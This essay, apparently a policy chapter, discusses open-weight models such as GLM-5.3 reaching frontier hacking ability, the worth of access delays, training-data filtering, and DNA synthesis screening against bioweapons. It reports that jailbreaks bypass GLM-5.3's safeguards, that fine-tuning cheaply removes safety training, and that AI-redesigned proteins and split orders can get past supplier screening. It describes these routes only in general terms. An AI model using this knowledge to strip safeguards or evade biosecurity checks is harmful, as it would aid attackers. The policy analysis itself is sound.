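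The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. In a statement reposted by traeai, the company acknowledged that the model's abilities could help defenders but also "create clear dual-use risks". It let selected security partners test the model for two weeks and then published the weights. The release came just under five months after Mythos Preview appeared, near the beginning of the predicted range.

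Whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview is less certain. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in September, says that models with such abilities "have now arrived". Fasano and colleagues ran both models on ExploitBench, a benchmark based on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

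If each attempt were independent, two equally good models would typically differ by about ten successes, so a difference of six means little. But the test covers only 41 flaws, which the models presumably attempted ten times each, and repeated attempts at the same flaw are not independent. The result is consistent with the models being equally good at this task, or with either being considerably better. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that on a separate Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 per cent and Mythos in 6 per cent. Kimi K3 completed none of the tasks. The difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos is again too small to show which is better.

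Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would benefit from restrictions on open-weight models. Tom's Hardware also notes that Anthropic is considering selling shares to the public. But a company selling access to Mythos would not normally want to advertise that a free model is nearly as good. Anthropic's interest is therefore a stronger reason to doubt its emphasis on GLM-5.3's weak safeguards than to doubt the model's scores.

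Several outside groups have tested GLM-5.3.

- CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

- The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and not identical test.

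- Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier.

If Epoch AI is counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August, its estimate corresponds to January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. In an analysis of its hacking index, which combines about fifteen tests, Epoch found Mythos Preview to be a major advance in building exploits. A model could match Mythos Preview on Chrome and still trail it on the index average. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have reached Mythos Preview's level on at least one important task within five months, but probably not on hacking in general.

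The evidence on GLM-5.3's safeguards is clearer. Simple techniques got around them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, and Irregular says the model refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular set. As released, the model often refuses harmful requests, but Anthropic made an altered version that refused only 6 per cent of them. Better refusals would probably not have helped much, since anyone with the weights could have removed them too.

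A machine like the eight-chip one in the earlier example would probably be powerful enough to run an altered version, and a criminal group can rent one. Tom's Hardware objects that running an altered version would take an enormous amount of computing power, which is true if the group has only a home computer.

The Straits Times reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that the launch gave both sides of the debate over open weights more credibility. Z.ai had taken the risk seriously enough to delay publication by two weeks, but that was a shorter head start than the four months or more that Anthropic's partners had already had. After those two weeks, nobody could extend the delay if defenders needed more time.

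### What a delay is worth

A restriction can deny people a capability for at most the lead time, but it is not the only cause of the lead time. Z.ai would have needed time to build GLM-5.3 even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Anthropic's restriction denied Mythos Preview to the criminals who would otherwise have opened accounts in those months, and may have made it harder for other developers to learn from the model's answers.

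After August, the restriction withheld only the capabilities that Mythos Preview had and GLM-5.3 lacked. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had argued in June that freely available models had already closed the gap. That was probably too early, because AISI found the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, comparable to models released before Mythos Preview, and CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

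For software, a few months can make a real difference. A flaw that takes two weeks to repair is gone well before a four-month lead runs out, provided somebody has found it and users install the update. Installing the update matters more than counts of repaired flaws suggest, because developers of open-source software often publish the code of a repair before the updated program reaches users. Anyone who compares the old and new code can then see where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. Each exploit worked after a single click by the victim.

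Some flaws last much longer, because the software is in equipment that nobody updates. If a factory replaces its control systems every ten years, a five-month lead covers about 4 per cent of that time. For that factory, restricting a model mainly postpones the danger, unless its owners use the five months to disconnect the equipment from the internet or protect it in some other way. The same is true of any weakness that people can't repair quickly.

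The United States' nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, from its first bomb test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949. That is 7 to 12 times the four to seven months that AISI measured. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

The closest AI equivalent to the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 is a second developer matching the first, not everyone doing so. AISI found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen in both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared in the same month. AI also spreads faster than nuclear weapons did because any group with the hardware can run a published model, whereas each new nuclear state after 1949 still had to get its own fissile material.

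### The case for open weights

Publishing weights has large benefits, mostly unrelated to weapons. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. A business can adapt the model to its work and doesn't have to worry that the developer will change it or shut it down. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, as AISI does in some of its safety research. The models are also cheap to use. A run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

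Defenders also benefit, particularly those who complain that restricted models refuse their requests. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

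Papadatos seems right about hospitals. Delangue's argument applies better to companies such as Hugging Face, which have the staff to use a new model immediately. Publishing a model helps attackers and defenders who can use it quickly, and leaves the slowest defenders relatively worse off.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to open weights would make countries that can't afford to train their own models depend on foreign companies. He cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud data centres, 30 of which offer the kind of chip that AI needs. A country without them can download a small open-weight model and run it on ordinary servers. Gomes also argues that restrictions may push users towards suppliers that nobody monitors, which would reduce what governments can see more than it would reduce the risk.

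His evidence for this includes chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 per cent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that office workers ignore inconvenient rules, which is not good evidence about terrorists or foreign governments. A restriction that drives some users elsewhere can also still be worthwhile if what they find there is less dangerous. But the argument about dependence is serious, because most people who would lose access have never wanted to attack anyone.

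Gomes adds that gated access doesn't fully solve the problem of removable safeguards. He describes an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a gated model, through OpenAI's own customisation service. It took ten examples and cost less than $0.20. This shows that a developer who sells customisation has to check what customers do with it. The developer can tighten those checks or stop selling the service, but nobody can do either for a model that people have already downloaded.

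Gomes would move the controls to the chips, which could record what they are running and block unapproved work. That would let people download weights while limiting what they could do with them. But existing chips lack these features and will keep working for years, a problem he acknowledges. Even a small supply of old chips would be enough to run a model that needs only eight.

According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open-weight models. If so, officials would examine some models that developers can still withdraw, but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

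### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers could keep many of the benefits of open weights by publishing models that never learned the most dangerous material. Refusal training teaches a model not to answer but leaves the knowledge in place, so a little further training can make that knowledge available again. Data filtering removes the dangerous documents before the model is trained.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and AISI trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology. The models trained on filtered data scored much lower than the others on tests of that subject but about as well on unrelated tests. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, equivalent to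 more than 2,000 books. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

That further training would take one data-centre chip about nine hours by the formula used earlier, so an attacker could easily afford the computing. Finding and preparing 2,000 books' worth of the right text would be harder. Filtering therefore works somewhat like blacking out the Nth Country physicists' reading list, which left the documents public but harder to find.

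The researchers also found in tests that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, so a user who has the right documents can get help understanding them. A model connected to a search engine could find some of those documents itself. The researchers therefore recommend combining filtering with other protections. Their models were also far smaller than those companies now publish, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science.

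Filtering training data is less promising for hacking than for biology. Dangerous biological knowledge is concentrated in a fairly small body of specialised writing, but a model that learns how programs work also learns a good deal about how they fail. A developer could remove published exploits from the training data, but removing everything about memory errors would make the model worse at fixing them. GLM-5.3's customers want it to find bugs in their code, and most of the skills it needs for that also make it good at attacking other people's code.

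## Biological weapons, where materials are easier to obtain

The materials for a biological weapon are harder to obtain than the computer needed to run an exploit from a downloaded model, but easier to obtain than the plutonium needed to build a nuclear bomb from a design. Hospitals, universities and drug companies buy most of the same equipment and supplies that a weapon maker would need, so buying them rarely looks suspicious. Governments license possession of the most dangerous pathogens, but many pathogens also occur in nature. People who can do the laboratory work reliably are often harder to find than the materials.

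| | Nuclear bomb | Cyberattack | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Enriched uranium or plutonium | An unrepaired flaw and the skill to exploit it | Laboratory skill and, for some pathogens, a sample |
| What is ordinary | Explosives, electronics, machine tools | Computers and an internet connection | Most equipment and supplies |
| Main control on materials | Guards, inspections, export licences | Almost none | Pathogen licences, export licences, screening of DNA orders |
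| What defenders can do if the knowledge spreads | Keep guarding the material | Repair the flaw | Refuse suspicious orders; prepare vaccines and hospitals |

Pathogens are also harder to account for than plutonium because they grow. A thief could take a trace of a bacterial culture and grow more, and the laboratory might find nothing missing. Biology therefore has no real equivalent of the significant quantity or the material balance. Pathogens also don't give off radiation that port detectors could pick up. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it. The US Defense Department shipped live anthrax bacteria for years to laboratories that were expecting dead samples.

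Some inputs are so ordinary that governments are only now restricting them. In October 2026 the British government proposed making it a crime to sell certain toxin-containing garden seeds to members of the public without a licence. According to the announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, police had found that the perpetrator of the Southport attack bought such seeds online.

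### From a sample to a sequence

For a few pathogens, the need for a sample used to be a barrier much like the need for plutonium. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed or handed over their stocks of the virus. Eventually only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially held any, so guarding those two was in principle enough to control access to the virus.

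In 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published an account of making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, without a sample of the virus. Instead, they worked from a genome that other scientists had published and bought the DNA from a commercial supplier. They wanted to develop a better vaccine, but critics pointed out that the same approach might work for smallpox, whose genome is also public.

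Evans's laboratory had studied this family of viruses for decades, so the experiment does not show that an amateur could have done the same. Knowledge had removed the need for a sample, but the work still took skill. The researchers also had to buy the DNA from a company that could have refused to sell it. Such companies are now the closest thing biology has to a point where someone can withhold the material.

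Officials had begun to worry about these companies earlier. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, mention the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA, and a 2006 case in which a newspaper reporter bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not adequately checked who was buying it.

### How a supplier checks an order

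A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence, written as a string of letters, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Screening takes place between the order and the shipment. In *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026) compare four sets of guidance, from the US and British governments, an industry consortium and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and find that they largely agree on what a supplier should do.

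1. The supplier checks who a new customer is. It asks for a name, an institution and a shipping address, looks for the name on government watchlists, and sees whether the email address matches the institution.

2. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing, and the supplier fills them.

3. If the software flags a "sequence of concern", the supplier checks the customer's identity more thoroughly, for example with a video call or a government ID. It also looks for evidence that the customer is a real scientist, such as publications, grants or a permit to work with the pathogen.

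4. The supplier asks what the DNA is for. A biosafety officer at the customer's institution can sign a form to confirm that the institution has approved the work.

5. If the customer is a reseller, the supplier finds out who is checking the final user.

6. The supplier ships the order, asks for more information or refuses.

Customer screening has weak points similar to those in vetting security professionals. Many customers describe their purpose only as "research purposes". Watchlists produce false matches between people with similar names, and suppliers told Carter and colleagues that genuine researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses. Some highly reputable laboratories have no formal process for approving an experiment, so nobody there can sign an approval form. Even a detailed answer can be hard to judge. At one workshop, a man with a doctorate in biomedical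 engineering tried to assess orders involving several unfamiliar organisms and came away with more sympathy for professional screeners.

DNA screening still has an advantage over a chatbot filter, because a supplier can refuse an order whether the customer planned it with a gated model, an open-weight model or a textbook. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* likewise argues that a dangerous design has to be physically made.

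The best precedent may be the control of chemicals used to make illegal drugs. These chemicals, like synthetic DNA, have many legitimate buyers, so the authorities look for unusual customers instead of restricting the whole supply. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body to the EU, recommends similar controls for biotechnology "products of concern", with licences for the people allowed to receive them.

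### Orders that screening can miss

In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could get past the screening software. They tested this only on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* says that screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, but that somebody has to keep paying for such updates and make sure suppliers install them. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules based on lists of known sequences may quickly become obsolete as AI tools improve.

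NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. This proof of concept puts a watermark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, so that a DNA supplier could check where a design came from. The watermark could help the supplier trust designs from a responsible developer's tool. A supplier could infer little from a missing watermark, since many proteins are not designed by AI and other AI tools don't have to add one.

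Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Each supplier would see only a harmless piece, which is the same compilation problem that troubled nuclear censors. Suppliers could compare orders, and *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a legal safe harbour to let them do so. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can also alter DNA without having it synthesised from scratch, and suppliers of synthetic DNA would not see that work.

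Benchtop synthesizers create a different kind of gap because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* therefore argues that screening has to extend beyond commercial suppliers. One solution is to make the machines run only jobs that screening software has authorised, much as Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring an electronic permit for AI chips. As with their proposal, the weakness is that machines already in laboratories will keep working without authorisation.

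Partial coverage is worth more if suppliers report suspicious orders as well as refusing them. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder, which include getting more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a particular order, 72 per cent of all suppliers would stop it. A buyer who could try three suppliers at random would still have about a 63 per cent chance of finding one that did not. But if every supplier that caught the order also reported it, the buyer would have a 72 per cent chance of being reported to the authorities on the first attempt.

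That calculation assumes the buyer does not know which suppliers are careless, so Monrad and colleagues also want governments and companies to avoid disclosing enough information for anyone to identify those suppliers. This is hard to reconcile with the need to convince the public that the system works.

### The rules in late 2026

Screening was voluntary at first. The US government published guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

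NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence), report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test whether suppliers can be fooled. New benchtop machines must refuse unauthorised jobs, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

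| Place | Status | Who has to screen | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers | Loss of federal funding |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody, though ministers are considering a law | None |
| European Union | Proposed regulation, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue |
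| China | No national policy | Nobody, though some large suppliers screen voluntarily | None |

The American policy doesn't cover people who buy DNA without federal funding, which would usually include terrorists. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many suppliers will probably screen all their customers, because running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start screening. NIST's work also depends on money that Congress may not provide.

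The U.S. Senate bill *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and cover every supplier. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening. Such rules would mostly burden DNA manufacturers rather than AI companies, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too.

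To make AI companies pay more of the cost, Pan and Cheng propose a tax on AI developers and consumers that rises with a model's assessed contribution to weapons risks. Some of the revenue would go to efforts to prevent proliferation. The tax could pay for NIST's testing, for example, but officials would first have to agree on how much risk each model adds.

Under Britain's guidance, suppliers should ask customers to update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, and to provide proof of legal authorisation for some sequences. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August that ministers were considering whether to amend existing laws to require screening. EU health ministers held their first debate on the proposed regulation in June, Agence Europe's *EU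 Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that countries do not have to adopt the ISO standard. A buyer refused in one country could therefore try another, and ChinaTalk says China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers. Commercial pressure may help more than diplomacy. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and that US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers want to sell to Americans. Two large Chinese companies, BGI and Tsingke, already belong to the industry consortium.

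### People who had the materials and failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, spent several years in the early 1990s trying to make biological weapons. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and scientifically trained members. It attempted several attacks with biological agents, but investigators have not confirmed that any killed anyone. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people.

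The anthrax that Aum's members sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 was the wrong material for an attack, because it was a strain used in animal vaccines. A better-informed group might have realised this. Aum's failure is therefore evidence that laboratory skill, knowledge and access to pathogens all matter, though it is often taken as proof that skill is the real barrier.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares state programmes with Aum's and argues that success depends on how an organisation is run as well as on what its members know. Experienced people have to stay long enough to teach others, and teams have to share their mistakes. Secrecy makes both harder. When the Soviet Union transferred production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, the plant took around five years to succeed, even though it received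 documents and experienced staff.

This extends the tacit-knowledge argument from the bomb to biology. It seems more persuasive here, because the Soviet plant wasn't waiting for plutonium.

The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, provide contrasting evidence. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. If so, he already had the pathogen and the training, and with a respectable employer he would have passed almost any customer check.

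### What AI developers restrict

AI companies worry most about people who lack that scientist's training. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help more capable groups create novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. OpenAI similarly rates the ability to help novices create known threats as "High" and the ability to help experts create highly dangerous new ones as "Critical".

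In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without model safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Like the significant quantity for fissile material, these thresholds determine when stricter controls apply, but a model's abilities can't be weighed. The developer has to assess its own product by combining test scores with experts' opinions about what "significantly" means.

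Developers add safeguards against biological weapons, such as Anthropic's extra filters, to models that may have reached the first threshold. They can also leave dangerous documents out of the training data.

The filters also block some legitimate scientists, so Anthropic can exempt vetted customers from some filters. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to improve outbreak detection and speed up work on vaccines. According to the announcement, as reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI will give the lab access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind Biodefense programme, and Anthropic will provide "trusted model access". The two companies have promised up to £200 million, mostly in computing and model credits.

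This is easier to arrange for one government-backed laboratory than for thousands of small ones. A developer could accept the same evidence that DNA suppliers use, such as a biosafety officer's signature, but then an institution with poor oversight would weaken both controls.

### When advice matters

The differences between these weapons suggest how much to rely on model safeguards. If a weapon needs material that guards can withhold, a model's advice adds little, and an occasional leak does limited harm. If the main barrier is knowledge or skill, prevention depends more on model safeguards, even though they let far more through than a vault does. Model safeguards would therefore matter least for nuclear bombs.

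Controls on horsepox samples would have seemed sufficient until someone worked out how to make the virus without one. Restricting a material may therefore work only until someone finds a way around the restriction. Advice that helps people replace a controlled material, or get it past a supplier, is worth filtering even when the material itself is well guarded. Fissile material is less vulnerable to this problem than most materials, because even someone with perfect instructions for enriching uranium would still have to build a plant.

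The second half of the argument depends on a model being able to supply both knowledge and skill. If attackers lack skill that comes only with practice, refusing to answer their questions protects nobody, because the answers wouldn't have been enough to make a weapon.

Sceptics doubt that AI gives novices much help in making biological weapons, and they have some experimental support. A randomised trial published in 2026 found that mid-2025 models did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed a set of laboratory tasks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work suggests that success also depends on an organisation sharing its mistakes and keeping its best staff, which a chatbot cannot make it do.

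Those who disagree can answer that much of laboratory skill is working out why something failed, and that a model can help with this at each attempt. They can also argue that a person with a good AI assistant needs fewer colleagues, and that a group of two has fewer organisational problems than a programme of hundreds. The models in the trial are also much less capable than current ones.

Automation could weaken the sceptics' case even if people's skills don't improve. Hindustan Times describes a project in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and making a protein is much simpler than making a weapon. But if laboratories for hire take over more of the hands-on work, they will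 need to check their customers as DNA suppliers do.

For now the sceptics seem right about complete beginners. They are less clearly right about people with some training, who already have part of the skill and may mainly lack advice. A useful experiment would give two groups of such people harmless tasks that require similar techniques, with current models available to one group and only the internet to the other. If one participant in 20 succeeded without a model and two in 20 succeeded with one, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need the developer to turn off the model's filters, because otherwise the test would measure the filters as well as the model.
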